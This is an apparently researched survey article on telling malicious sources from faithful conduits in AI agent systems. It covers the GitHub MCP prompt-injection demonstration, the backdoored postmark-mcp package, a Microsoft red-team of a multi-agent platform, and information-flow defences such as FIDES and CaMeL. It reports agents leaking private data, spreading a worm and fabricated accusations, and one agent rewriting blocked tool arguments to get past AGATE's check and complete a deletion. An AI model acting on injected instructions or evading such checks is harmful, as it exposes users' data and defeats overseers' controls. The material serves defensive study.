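# Telling malicious sources from faithful conduits: how agents and evaluators assign blame and trust

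## Sources, conduits and the cases between

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, carries out a task by taking actions as well as writing text. It opens files, searches the web, sends mail and hands parts of the job to other agents. Much of what it reads is second-hand, such as web pages written by strangers or another agent's summary of somebody's document. When something harmful reaches an agent, the component that delivered it may have written it or may have passed it on unchanged from somewhere else. A component here is any part of the system that emits content, such as a tool, a document, a memory store or another agent. Security engineers need to tell these two cases apart while a system is running, and investigators need to do so after the damage, as does anyone deciding which components to keep using.

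### A hostile issue and a copied mailbox

In May 2025 Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, of the Zurich firm Invariant Labs, demonstrated an attack on agents connected to GitHub, the site where programmers store and discuss code (*GitHub MCP Exploited*, 2025). A user has one public repository, or project folder, and several private ones, and has linked an agent to the account through GitHub's official tool server, a program that fetches data from GitHub for the agent. Anyone can post an "issue", a bug report or request, on a public repository. The attacker posts one containing instructions for any agent that reads it. When the user later asks the agent to look through the open issues, the tool server returns the attacker's issue unchanged, and the agent (Claude 4 Opus in the demonstration) follows the instructions. It reads the private repositories and copies what it finds into a proposed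 code change on the public one, where the attacker can see it. The researchers used demonstration repositories, and the leaked information included the name of a private project, a plan to move to South America and a salary.

The other incident had real victims. In September 2025 the security firm Koi reported that postmark-mcp, a tool server that lets agents send email through the Postmark mail service, was copying every message to its developer. He had copied Postmark's published code to npm, a public store of JavaScript packages, under the same name, then inserted one line in version 1.0.16 that added a hidden recipient to each email. Koi asked him for an explanation but got none, and he deleted the package.

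Some of the figures reported for this case need care. Koi described tools that behave well "for months" before turning malicious, but The Hacker News (2025) reports that this one was uploaded on 15 September and the malicious version followed on 17 September. It also reports 1,643 downloads in total, while Koi counted 1,500 a week. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected by guessing that a fifth of one week's downloads were in active use. Applying the same fraction to the total gives about 330, so the choice of download figure makes little difference, but both results depend on that guess.

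Only postmark-mcp did something its users had not asked of it, though both incidents were reported as security failures of a tool server. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* describes the GitHub incident that way in its headline, but the article says that "everything here is working as designed". Invariant Labs' account is also inconsistent. Its conclusion refers to a critical vulnerability affecting the GitHub server, but its discussion of scope explains that the server's code has no flaw and that the problem arises "even with fully trusted tools". The discussion of scope is right, and heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* agrees that the demonstration exploits no bug in the server.

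### How an agent comes to obey a stranger

Both servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside systems. Its documentation compares it to a USB-C port. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) describe three parts in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. The host is the application the user sees, with the language model inside it; the client connects the host to a server; and the server offers tools and runs them. For a flight booking, the client requests a list of tools from the airline's server, and the model picks a flight search. The server runs the search and returns the results. The host then gives them to the model, which writes an answer or calls another tool.

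The weak point is where the results go to the model. A language model receives the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and everything the tools return as one long sequence of tokens (short fragments of text), and repeatedly predicts what comes next. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with a database. A programmer can pass user input to a database through a parameterised query, which puts the input in a slot that the database engine never executes. A language model has no such slot, so although it helps to mark passages as data and train the model to give instructions priority over anything in them, neither measure creates an enforced boundary between instructions and data.

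Prompt injection exploits the missing boundary by placing text in content an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. In David C's example, a recruiting system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. He doubts that anyone will ever fix this as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection, and advises designers to treat the model as "inherently confusable" and limit what it can do when confused.

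*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) uses the term "attribution confusion" for an agent's inability to tell its user's instructions from those embedded in a page or an email. It also covers harm that involves no instructions. For example, an agent reviewing a research paper may read in it that leading experts regard the work as the best in its field, and so score it too generously. Who wrote a passage therefore matters even when the passage contains no instructions.

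### Animator, author and principal

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) divided the everyday notion of a speaker into three roles. The animator is the "talking machine" that produces the sound, the author chooses the sentiments and the words, and the principal is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to what they say. One person usually fills all three roles, but reading a deposition aloud separates them, as does simultaneous translation. An interpreter animates a politician's speech that a speechwriter may have authored, and the politician is the principal. Goodwin (2007), in *Interactive Footing*, applied the scheme to a story in which a woman, Ann, repeats something her husband Don said, and Don is responsible for the remark even though Ann is its animator.

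In the GitHub demonstration, the tool server was the animator and the attacker was the author. The damage occurred because the agent mistook its user for the principal, acting as if the user stood behind the attacker's words.

Goffman's principal is the party who answers for the words. Writers on AI agents instead use "principal" for a party whose instructions the agent is meant to follow, such as its user or operator. The person who posts a hostile issue may well be a principal in Goffman's sense, committed to every word, and still have no standing to direct anybody's agent.

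Goffman's scheme also leaves out two things that matter for software. First, his "author" chooses both the sentiments and the words, whereas a program that summarises a document puts someone else's sentiments into new words. Second, he does not consider what the animator knew.

### Six roles

Those gaps supply two questions to put to any component that delivered something harmful: did it change the content, and what did it know?

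| Role | Did it change the content? | What did it know? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | It composed the content, or deliberately set it going | Usually what the content would do | The person who posted the hostile issue; postmark-mcp 1.0.16 |
| Faithful conduit | No change of meaning | Nothing of the harm | GitHub's tool server, returning the issue |
| Altering conduit | Yes: it rewrote, summarised or reframed | Usually nothing of the harm | A summariser that turns "the customer says a manager approved this" into "a manager approved this" |
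| Infected agent | Perhaps; it repeats the content or acts on it | It took the content for a legitimate instruction | Claude in the GitHub demonstration |
| Knowing relay | Usually not | That the content was harmful | An agent that flags a message as an attack in its own log, then forwards it without the flag |
| Careless relay | Usually not | Nothing, because it skipped a check that was its job | An auditing agent that passes on "all tests passed" without opening the test results |

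A component's role depends on the piece of content it is handling, so one component can have several roles at once. The postmark-mcp package delivered the text of its users' emails unchanged but added an extra recipient, so it was a faithful conduit for the text and the source of the addition. In the GitHub demonstration, Claude was infected by the issue and also wrote the code change that leaked the data, though at the attacker's prompting.

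*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that bear on how much it matters whether a conduit alters what it carries. An agent received a claim through other agents and had to decide whether to take a protected action, such as a payment, based on that claim, which might be false. One experiment, with 120 tasks and four models, varied the route but kept the final wording fixed. None of 27 comparisons reached the paper's threshold for a large effect, a difference of at least ten percentage points with a confidence interval that excluded zero. In another experiment, with 30 tasks, the relaying agents could rewrite the message, and ten of 27 comparisons reached the threshold.

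The direction of the effect then depended on the model. In one setting, replacing one route with another cut the rate of payments and similar actions on false claims by 33.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 16.7 for Claude, raised it by 6.7 for Llama, and made no difference for Nemotron. That is decent support for treating rewriting separately from carrying. It is weaker evidence that routes are harmless, because the fixed-wording experiment did not tell the deciding agent which route the message had taken, and the test was not designed to establish that the routes were equivalent.

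The summariser in the table causes harm by keeping the claim of approval but omitting the fact that nobody checked it. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) calls this verification-status laundering. It can happen without an attacker or a false sentence, because a relay can drop that fact just by shortening the message.

It is harder to judge whether a machine knew what it was relaying than whether a person did. A server that copies text from a database cannot know anything, so the question becomes what its operator knew. For a model, the usable evidence is what information it had received and what it did with it. A log entry that flags a message as hostile is about the best evidence of this kind. A component that knowingly relays a hostile message is not always at fault. A spam filter does its job when it forwards such a message to a moderator, marked as hostile. But a component that forwards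 an attack in order to bring about the harm is a source, because it deliberately set that harm in motion. Legal rules also consider what an intermediary knew, but apply their own tests.

A relay is careless only if it had a duty to check, and people disagree about who has that duty. An auditing agent clearly does, since checking is its only purpose. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) examines accountability layers that relay information they should check. The duty is less clear for the official MCP registry, a public list of tool servers. Errico and colleagues point out that a developer can get a server listed by proving ownership of a code repository or a web domain, and warn that users may wrongly take the listing as a sign that the server was vetted. The registry is a faithful conduit for whatever developers submit if it is offered only as a list, but a careless relay if users can reasonably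 expect more.

Harm can occur without a malicious party. Errico and colleagues describe an agent that exposes a password while trying to fix a bug, even though every tool call is well formed and the agent follows every policy. Nothing infected the agent, and it composed the leak itself, so it is a non-malicious source under the definitions above.

### Remove, filter or repair

The roles matter because they call for different remedies. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) tells users to uninstall postmark-mcp, change any password ever sent through it, and search their mail logs for the hidden recipient. Filtering the package's inputs would not have helped, because the harmful line was in the package's own code. Deleting the package from npm did not help existing users either, since their installed copies kept sending mail to the hidden recipient.

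Uninstalling GitHub's server would have been the opposite mistake. The hostile issue would have stayed in the public repository, where other tools could still fetch it, and the user would have lost a working connection. Invariant Labs instead recommended limits on the agent, such as letting it access only one repository per session. GitHub kept the server and restricted its inputs. In December 2025, GitHub (2025) introduced a lockdown mode, which withholds content in public repositories from people who lack permission to change the code, and began stripping hidden text from issues and code changes by default. In August, it had already begun scanning tool calls on public repositories for passwords and keys to help prevent leaks.

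Filtering can block useful content. When a contributor first proposed restricting content by permission, DevClass called the idea crude because outsiders write many of the useful bug reports. GitHub acknowledges this in its documentation, which lists tasks for which users may leave lockdown off, including sorting incoming issues and detecting spam, where strangers' text is the whole input. Stripping hidden text loses less useful content, but it catches fewer attacks because hostile requests in plain view still get through. It also makes the server an altering conduit, by design and for good reason, so an investigator can no longer assume that the agent read what the author posted.

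Model Context Protocol (2026) draws a similar distinction in discussing the labels that servers attach to tools. A server can label a tool read-only and then delete the user's files, so the label is only as reliable as the server is honest. Another label marks tools that interact with the open world, through which even an honest server may return malicious content. Risk also depends on the whole session, because whether a tool that searches email is dangerous depends on what else the agent can do.

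Some servers can be exploited because of a bug in their own code. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such a flaw in Anthropic's own server for git, the version-control program. The server was supposed to stay inside one repository, but before a release in December 2025 it did not properly check the paths it received, so an attacker could steer it to files elsewhere. It had written nothing hostile, but it was not simply passing content along either, and a patch fixed the problem. No patch to GitHub's server could have fixed the hostile issue, because that server had no faulty code.

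Names can mislead people about who is to blame as badly as roles can. The malicious package had the same name as a legitimate project, and Postmark had to state publicly that it was not involved with the package and that its own service was unaffected. A company that cancelled its Postmark account because of the headlines, without checking which package its agents had installed, would have dropped a sound supplier and kept the program that was copying its mail.

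## What a receiver cannot tell from the message alone

An agent that receives harmful content usually knows which component sent it, but often cannot tell from the message alone whether that component was the source or a conduit. Computer scientists proved a version of this while working out how several computers can agree on a course of action when some are faulty. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) presents it as a story about an army camped around a city.

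### One commander, two lieutenants

A commander sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to each of two lieutenants by messenger. One of the three may be a traitor, who can tell different people different things. The loyal ones want a procedure which guarantees that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he gave. The messages are "oral", meaning that the sender controls everything in them, so a lieutenant who reports what the commander told him cannot prove it.

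Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander. Lieutenant 2 then tells him, "he said 'retreat'". Two different histories could have produced this.

| Who lies | Commander's order to Lieutenant 1 | Commander's order to Lieutenant 2 | What Lieutenant 2 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 2 (the relay) | attack | attack | "he said 'retreat'" |
| The commander (the source) | attack | retreat | "he said 'retreat'" |

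Lieutenant 1 sees only the second and fourth columns, and they are the same in both rows. If Lieutenant 2 is the liar, the commander is loyal, so Lieutenant 1 must attack. He has the same evidence when the commander is the liar, so he must attack then too. But in that case Lieutenant 2 is loyal and in the mirror-image position: he has heard "retreat" from the commander and "he said 'attack'" from Lieutenant 1, and by the same reasoning he must retreat. Two loyal lieutenants now carry out opposite orders, which breaks the first guarantee. A better procedure would not help, since any procedure has to work from what the lieutenants have heard. (Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments in this field often mislead, and point to a rigorous proof.)

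*What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) examines the same difficulty in commercial services that pass a customer's requests to a language model's provider and return the answers. Each service decrypts the request before forwarding it, so it can change the instructions, choose another model or edit the answer. It also controls the model name and the invoice that the customer sees. When several of these services handle one request, a bad answer may reveal a problem without showing which service caused it.

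### How many loyal parties it takes

Adding loyal parties helps. With unsigned messages, Lamport and colleagues showed, the generals can have both guarantees only if there are more than 3m of them for m traitors:

n ≥ 3m + 1

One traitor therefore requires four generals, two require seven and three require ten. The proof reduces larger armies to the case of three generals. Suppose some procedure let 3m generals cope with m traitors. Three generals could use it by each playing the parts of m generals. A single traitor among the three would control only m parts, so the procedure would let the three cope with one traitor, which is impossible.

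With four generals, the commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each follows the majority of the three values he now holds. If the commander orders an attack and Lieutenant 3 falsely reports "retreat", Lieutenant 2 holds "attack", "attack" and "retreat", and correctly attacks. He cannot tell who lied, because he would hold the same three values if a treacherous commander had sent "attack" to Lieutenants 1 and 2 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 3. The fourth general lets the loyal ones act together, which is what a running system needs, but may not help an investigator identify the traitor.

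*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) studies the problem in language-model agents that criticise one another's answers until they agree. It argues against methods that rely on agents' reports of their own reliability, because a hostile agent can falsify those too.

Fewer honest parties are needed when the source is trusted. Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026), in *MIRROR*, consider an honest sender and an honest receiver with untrusted gateways between them. The sender transmits one fixed message over k routes, and the receiver accepts a version only if more than half of the k routes agree on it. Five routes can then tolerate two hostile ones, provided the routes fail independently. If one company runs three of the five, an attacker who takes over that company controls the vote. Even separate companies may rent the same machines. Lun and colleagues did not test the independence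 assumption, since all their routes ran over one shared backend. Their method also gives limited help with assigning blame, because a route that delivers nothing may be hostile or may just have broken down.

### What a signature adds

The generals' arithmetic also assumes that the receiver knows who is speaking, but agents can misidentify the speaker. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an experiment in which an attacker took on the display name of an agent's owner on the chat service Discord. In the channel where the agent already knew its owner, it checked the attacker's permanent user ID and refused to comply. In a different channel, it accepted the attacker as its owner and complied with requests to shut down the system, delete files and hand over administrator access.

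Suppose instead that each general can sign his orders, that anyone can check a signature, and that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter his signed text unnoticed. Each lieutenant forwards the commander's signed order with his own signature added. If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, he can no longer claim that the commander said "retreat", because he has no signed order to show. He can only forward "attack" or keep quiet. If the commander is the traitor and signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other, the lieutenants exchange the orders, see that he signed both, and know that he is a traitor. Since they now hold the same orders, a rule agreed in advance, such as retreating when orders conflict, leads them to the same action. With signatures, the procedure works for any number of traitors.

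In *Crime and Punishment in Distributed Byzantine Decision Tasks*, Civit, Gilbert and colleagues call this kind of evidence a proof of culpability, meaning a set of messages that one party could not have sent together while following the rules. The proof is self-contained, so Lieutenant 1 can show it to someone who trusts neither him nor the commander.

The two orders must concern the same decision, though. Otherwise, a lieutenant who kept a genuine "retreat" order from last week could produce it today and make a loyal commander appear to have sent conflicting orders. Lamport and colleagues recommend numbering the messages to prevent this.

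### Silence and consistent lies

Signatures help much less when a message goes missing. If Lieutenant 1 receives a signed "attack" order and hears nothing from Lieutenant 2, he cannot tell whether the commander sent Lieutenant 2 no order, Lieutenant 2 is withholding it, or a message was lost on the way. "The Byzantine Generals Problem" rules out the last possibility by assuming that every message arrives, but it acknowledges that real communication lines fail. Detecting a missing message also requires a time limit, which depends on a known maximum delay and roughly synchronised clocks.

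Many networks cannot guarantee a maximum delay. Civit and colleagues proved that without such a guarantee, any irrevocable finding of guilt must rest on a message that someone wrongly sent, because a finding based on silence could convict a party whose message was only late. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) applies this distinction in a system that checks computers' signed records of their messages. The system marks a computer as "exposed" when there is proof of misbehaviour, but only as "suspected" when it has failed to acknowledge a message, and it withdraws the suspicion if the acknowledgement arrives. *Multimmit* (2026), a paper on transaction ordering, calls omission "not even attributable". An agent that suppresses a security warning therefore leaves weaker evidence than one that signs and forwards a doctored version.

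A signature also doesn't show whether an order is good. A commander who signs the same disastrous order to everyone passes every check, because "loyal" in the generals' problem means only following the procedure. Lamport and colleagues decline to define a bad plan. They note that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their method can only ensure that every processor uses the same value. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale; exposing it takes outside information, such as a second station or a satellite image. Ghosh (2026) notes in *PCM* that a lying agent with its own key can sign its own false message.

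Zhu and colleagues also measured how agents respond to such credentials. They used pairs of tasks in which an identical claim was true in one and false in the other, and the agent had no way to tell which. In one study of 24 tasks, attaching an authenticated delegation of authority made Claude 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to choose the protected action when the claim was false, and Nemotron 33 to 38 points. Both models' willingness rose by about as much when the claim was true, so the gap between true and false cases stayed within about four points. The credential made the agents more compliant but no better at spotting falsehoods. That study combined proof of identity with a grant of authority. In a separate study that used a verified identity alone, Nemotron became *less* willing to act on both true and false claims, while on false claims Claude stayed at 0% and Llama at 98.3%.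 The effect of a credential seems to depend heavily on the model.

### A request that its target could not trace

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (April 2026) describes researchers' attacks on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a human user. A timer activated it every few minutes, and it could post on a public forum, send direct messages, trade goods and transfer money. Agents voted on one another's posts, and agents with low scores lost access to some tools. By the time of the tests, the agents had accumulated weeks of conversation.

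One attack used an intermediary. An agent called Bob held sensitive details about its user, including a disability accommodation and a medical schedule. Without ever contacting Bob, the attacker, Alice, sent one direct message to a third agent, Charlie, saying that Charlie was Bob's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about Bob's setup and report back.

Charlie wrote Bob a new, friendly message instead of forwarding Alice's terse instruction, and did not mention Alice. It introduced itself as Bob's buddy, said it wanted to be useful, and asked what Bob's user hoped to do and whether there had been any "friction points so far". Over five messages, Bob disclosed the accommodation, the medical schedule, the user's preferred pharmacy and an emergency contact, and Charlie passed them all to Alice. Charlie's own user did not know that Charlie was working for someone else.

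Bob knew less than Lieutenant 1, who knew that there was a commander. Bob had one message from one agent, and it would have read the same if Charlie had thought of the questions itself or if a legitimate administrator had assigned the buddy role. Signatures would not have identified Alice as the source. The generals' method depends on each lieutenant forwarding the original order with the commander's signature, but Charlie wrote a new message that it could honestly have signed as its own. A perfect check would have correctly shown Bob that the request came from Charlie. In the terms used earlier, Charlie was an infected agent and Alice the source, but only someone who had seen the first message could tell.

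Other agents on the platform gave the attacker summaries of their peers' private messages, and some forwarded fake security alerts to their human users, whom the attacker had never contacted.

### Crowds, false witnesses and a worm

In a second attack, the researchers manipulated one agent into posting a false claim that another was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few more to upvote it and comment. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted it. Others invented supporting details, such as the accused agent "probing for access permissions", and an agent that called the thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes. Nothing in the activity could be traced to the attacker. An investigator counting witnesses would have found dozens of agents repeating or adding to one planted claim. The agents that invented details were the sources of those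 details, though not of the original accusation.

A third attack targeted agents that try to check what they are told. Three accounts with official-sounding names, all controlled by the attacker, separately told a victim about the same fictitious audit and named one another as people who could confirm it. Many agents complied. One listed five of its real correspondents with a summary of each conversation, and another added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions. The first had received all three messages within eight seconds, which suggested coordination, but it did not act on this. Some agents refused, and one of them noted that agreement among several accounts did not prove their authority.

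Majority rules fail here because they count parties, and the attacker was one person with three accounts. If each account counts as a traitor, the Byzantine generals bound requires at least ten parties in total. Even that would give little protection, because the attacker could add another account through ordinary registration.

The fourth attack was a worm, a message that gets each recipient to pass it on. It reached all six agents in the test group, and each disclosed private data, picked the next recipient and forwarded the instructions. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, using over 100 model calls, until the agents hit their activity limits. (*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, a later Microsoft post by Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026), describes such messages passing through more than 100 agents, but the original account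 of the experiment gives six.) Every agent after the first received the message from another victim. Blocking the immediate sender would have punished the wrong party and left the attacker free to start again.

Researchers at Microsoft Research also saw some agents begin to resist attacks. One agent wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. The researchers ran no comparison without the manifesto, so its effect is hard to judge.

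The Microsoft Research study is a set of case studies, and in much of it the researchers knew who the attacker was because they had played the part. This makes it good evidence that these failures can happen, but it gives little indication of how often they do. The researchers write that "many agents complied" with the fake audit, but they do not report how many they approached. The agents ran on a mixture of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models, all now superseded, and the researchers do not break down the results by model. Microsoft Research itself calls for controlled benchmarks to measure the risks.

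### A record or an experiment

Bob could not have found Alice by reading Charlie's message more closely, because the evidence was in Alice's instruction to Charlie. A platform that had kept that instruction and its arrival time could have shown that it came before the questionnaire and matched it in substance. Microsoft Research recommends clear records of which agents told what to whom, with tracing across agents. Somebody other than the suspects has to keep those records, or at least be able to check them. Haeberlen and colleagues describe an accomplice that sees another computer break the rules and withholds the evidence. The remaining computers see only correct behaviour and cannot expose the culprit.

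Even a complete record shows only the order of the messages and how similar they are. Charlie might have questioned Bob anyway, since agents on the platform started conversations unprompted. One way to find out is to run Charlie again from the same state without Alice's message and see whether the questionnaire still appears. This takes several runs because a language model's output varies.

Lieutenant 1 has the same two options. He could obtain a copy of the commander's order to Lieutenant 2, made before Lieutenant 2 could alter it, which would settle what the commander said that day. Without a copy, he could arrange for Lieutenant 2 to relay orders whose contents he already knows, then check whether they arrive unchanged. If they arrive changed, Lieutenant 2 is an unreliable relay, but this does not prove that he changed the original order. If they arrive intact, Lieutenant 2 may be honest,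 or he may have guessed that it was a test.

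## Labelling content by origin inside an agent

Nothing in Charlie's questionnaire pointed to Alice because Microsoft's platform did not link a new message to the earlier messages that led to it. Information-flow control provides that link through labels. The software around an agent labels each piece of data, derives a label for everything the agent makes from that data, and checks the labels before an action takes effect. Because the labels are separate from the text, a summary that omits "nobody has checked this" still carries the unchecked source's label.

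### The rule for combining labels

Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Her labels form a lattice, an ordering of which labels may flow to which, in which any two labels have a lowest label above both. That label is called their join (written ⊔), and an output takes the join of its inputs:

label(output) = label(input 1) ⊔ label(input 2)

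Denning's aim was to stop secrets from leaking. In a 1977 report for the MITRE Corporation, Kenneth Biba reversed the scheme to protect against unreliable data. One of his policies lowers a program's trust level to that of the least reliable data it has read. Much the same happens to an agent's context, the accumulated text that its model reads at each step.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses integrity labels, which can list everyone who may have written the data, and secrecy labels, which can list everyone who may read it. Of the two, the integrity label helps to tell a source from a conduit. Suppose A, B or C may have written one document, and B, C or D another. Text made from both has four possible writers, because its label includes everyone on either list. If the same lists named permitted readers, only B and C could read the text,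 because only they are on both lists.

### Copying text and steering decisions

In an explicit flow, content moves into the output, as when a summary quotes an email. In an implicit flow, content determines what the agent does next without appearing in the result. For example, an agent may start forwarding mail to a new address because of instructions in a bogus "policy" email, and the forwarded messages will contain none of the policy's text.

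Implicit flows are hard to track even in ordinary programs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) adapts a decades-old puzzle to show this. A program sets two public flags, *tmp* and *rich*, to true. If a secret bank balance is above a threshold, it sets *tmp* to false. Then, if *tmp* is still true, it sets *rich* to false. As a result, *rich* ends up true exactly when the balance is high. When the balance is high, the program skips the line that changes *rich*, so a tracker that updates labels only on lines the program runs still labels *rich* public, and the program can email it to anyone.

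Agents also leak information through what they refuse to do. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, had an outsider ask an agent to tidy a shared page that mixed real and invented records about a person. The agent refused to delete the real records, and so revealed which ones they were.

### A payment, step by step

A user asks an assistant to summarise an email from a roofing contractor. The email also contains a request for a £2,400 deposit, payable to a new account. The operator allows only the user to influence payments. Each label below lists who could have written the labelled content.

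| Step | Content | Possible writers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's request | user | Trusted |
| 2 | The email, fetched by a mail tool | outsider | Untrusted |
| 3 | The model's context after reading both | user, outsider | Untrusted |
| 4 | The summary | user, outsider | Allowed: it only goes to the user |
| 5 | A proposed payment of £2,400 | user, outsider | Blocked before the payment tool runs |

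The check at step 5 compares the list with the policy and never examines the email's wording, so phrasing the request more cleverly doesn't help the attacker. But if the user had written "read the email and pay the deposit", every label would be the same, and the assistant would refuse a payment the user wanted.

### FIDES and CaMeL

Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, built FIDES to reduce that loss. It labels every message, tool argument and tool result. When a tool returns data less trusted than the planning model's context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. For the roofing email, the planner would call a second, quarantined model, which has no tools, to write the summary into another variable. The request for a deposit never enters the planner's context, so that context stays trusted and contains nothing to prompt a payment. The contractor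 could still spoil the summary, for example by telling the quarantined model to leave it blank.

Sometimes the planner needs information from the email, such as whether it asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer and record that restriction in the label. A policy may then let the answer influence an action, since one bit cannot carry an instruction. The sender can still cause a false "yes". Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their benchmark tests.

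CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), makes its plan before reading any outside text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools and environment, and writes the whole plan as a Python program. A quarantined model processes outside text where the program calls for it. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks which values depend on which, and applies the operator's policies at each tool call. An outside email can affect which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a step.

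Planning once also uses fewer tokens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) compared the two designs in agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL-style version had a token overhead of 1.88 times the undefended agent's use, and the FIDES-style version had an overhead of 29.6 times, because it sent the planner the full history at every step.

### What the checks cost on AgentDojo

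Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts, plus planted instructions that try to divert the agent. By Costa and colleagues' count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o and none against FIDES with its policy checks on. The ordinary agent also stopped every attack once it had label checks. FIDES's advantage lay in how many tasks it could still finish when nobody was attacking:

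| Tasks completed (%) | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary agent, label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

FIDES recovered eight of the 42 points lost to the checks. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model that has since been superseded, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew to 16 points.

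Evaluations from 2026 show a similar drop in task completion for CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL's released code on the full benchmark and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL finished only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's policy checks halved its success on the banking tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without such checks on AssetOpsBench, where one agent delegates to four others, and measured an average loss of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The loss was 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so models that plan better seem to lose less. Peters-Gill and colleagues first had to document the format of every tool's output, because CaMeL's planner writes code to handle results it has not seen. An evaluation that skipped this step would understate CaMeL's performance.

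*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports security results that conflict sharply with other findings. The most successful group of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against CaMeL 0.3% of the time with a Qwen model, 28% with DeepSeek and 36% with a GPT-5.6 model. On WASP, a web-browsing benchmark, FIDES let through more attacks than no defence with all three models. That is odd for a system that works by hiding text and blocking actions, and it suggests that the rival systems did not work properly after being moved to a new test harness. The figures are therefore weak evidence against CaMeL's design.

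AgentDojo's scoring can also count a failed attack as a success. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a case in which the attacker planted a recommendation for hotel B in hotel A's reviews. The agent booked hotel A, as the user had asked, and quoted the reviews in its answer. The attack was scored as successful because the answer contained hotel B's name.

### Looking for the source in the output

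FIDES and CaMeL assume that anything a model has read may have influenced what it writes. A more precise system would look for signs that a particular source did influence the output. Copied text is the obvious sign, but language models constantly reword what they read. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a web page whose hidden text asks a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its memo, in polished language. The memo reveals the diagnosis and the treatment but contains no string from the page.

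Their auditor, NeuroTaint, published in April 2026, works through an agent's log after the run. It starts with a unique marker that it planted in the source, and checks whether the marker turns up in a later tool call. Failing that, it measures overlap:

overlap = length of the longest common subsequence ÷ length of the shorter text

A score of 0.15 raises an alarm. If the score is counted in words, a 40-word email needs to share only six words, in order, with a web page to reach it. To catch reworded text, NeuroTaint compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It compares the whole source first and then chunks of it, so that a short passage does not get lost in a long page. If neither method finds a match, NeuroTaint checks for implicit flow. A judge model reads the log with the suspect source replaced by a neutral placeholder and predicts whether the agent would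 still have made the call. The judge also estimates its own confidence in that prediction.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on their own set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, content from an untrusted source reached or influenced a sensitive action. NeuroTaint detected 187 of those 200 cases and raised 16 false alarms on the other 200. Ten of its 13 misses involved text that had been reworded repeatedly or recalled from memory much later. On the same scenarios, FIDES detected 108 cases and raised 106 false alarms.

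The comparison puts FIDES at a disadvantage because it is designed to block actions in advance, and possible influence is reason enough to do that. FIDES also flagged nothing on four of the frameworks, apparently because of an integration problem, and these account for 40 of its 92 misses. Still, the false alarms show that a path from a source to an action is poor evidence that anything harmful passed along it. NeuroTaint's alarms would be less reliable outside the laboratory, where real cases make up less than half of runs. If 100 of 10,000 runs were real cases and its error rates held, it would catch about 94 of them and raise 792 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in nine would be genuine.

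*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) looks for copying while the agent is running. It stores 12-character fragments of what the agent reads and compares them with the arguments of later tool calls. In one test, a memory file falsely stated that the user had given standing approval for permanently deleting mail. AGATE denied a call because its arguments matched stored fragments. The agent then rewrote the arguments, and a call to the simulated deletion tool went through.

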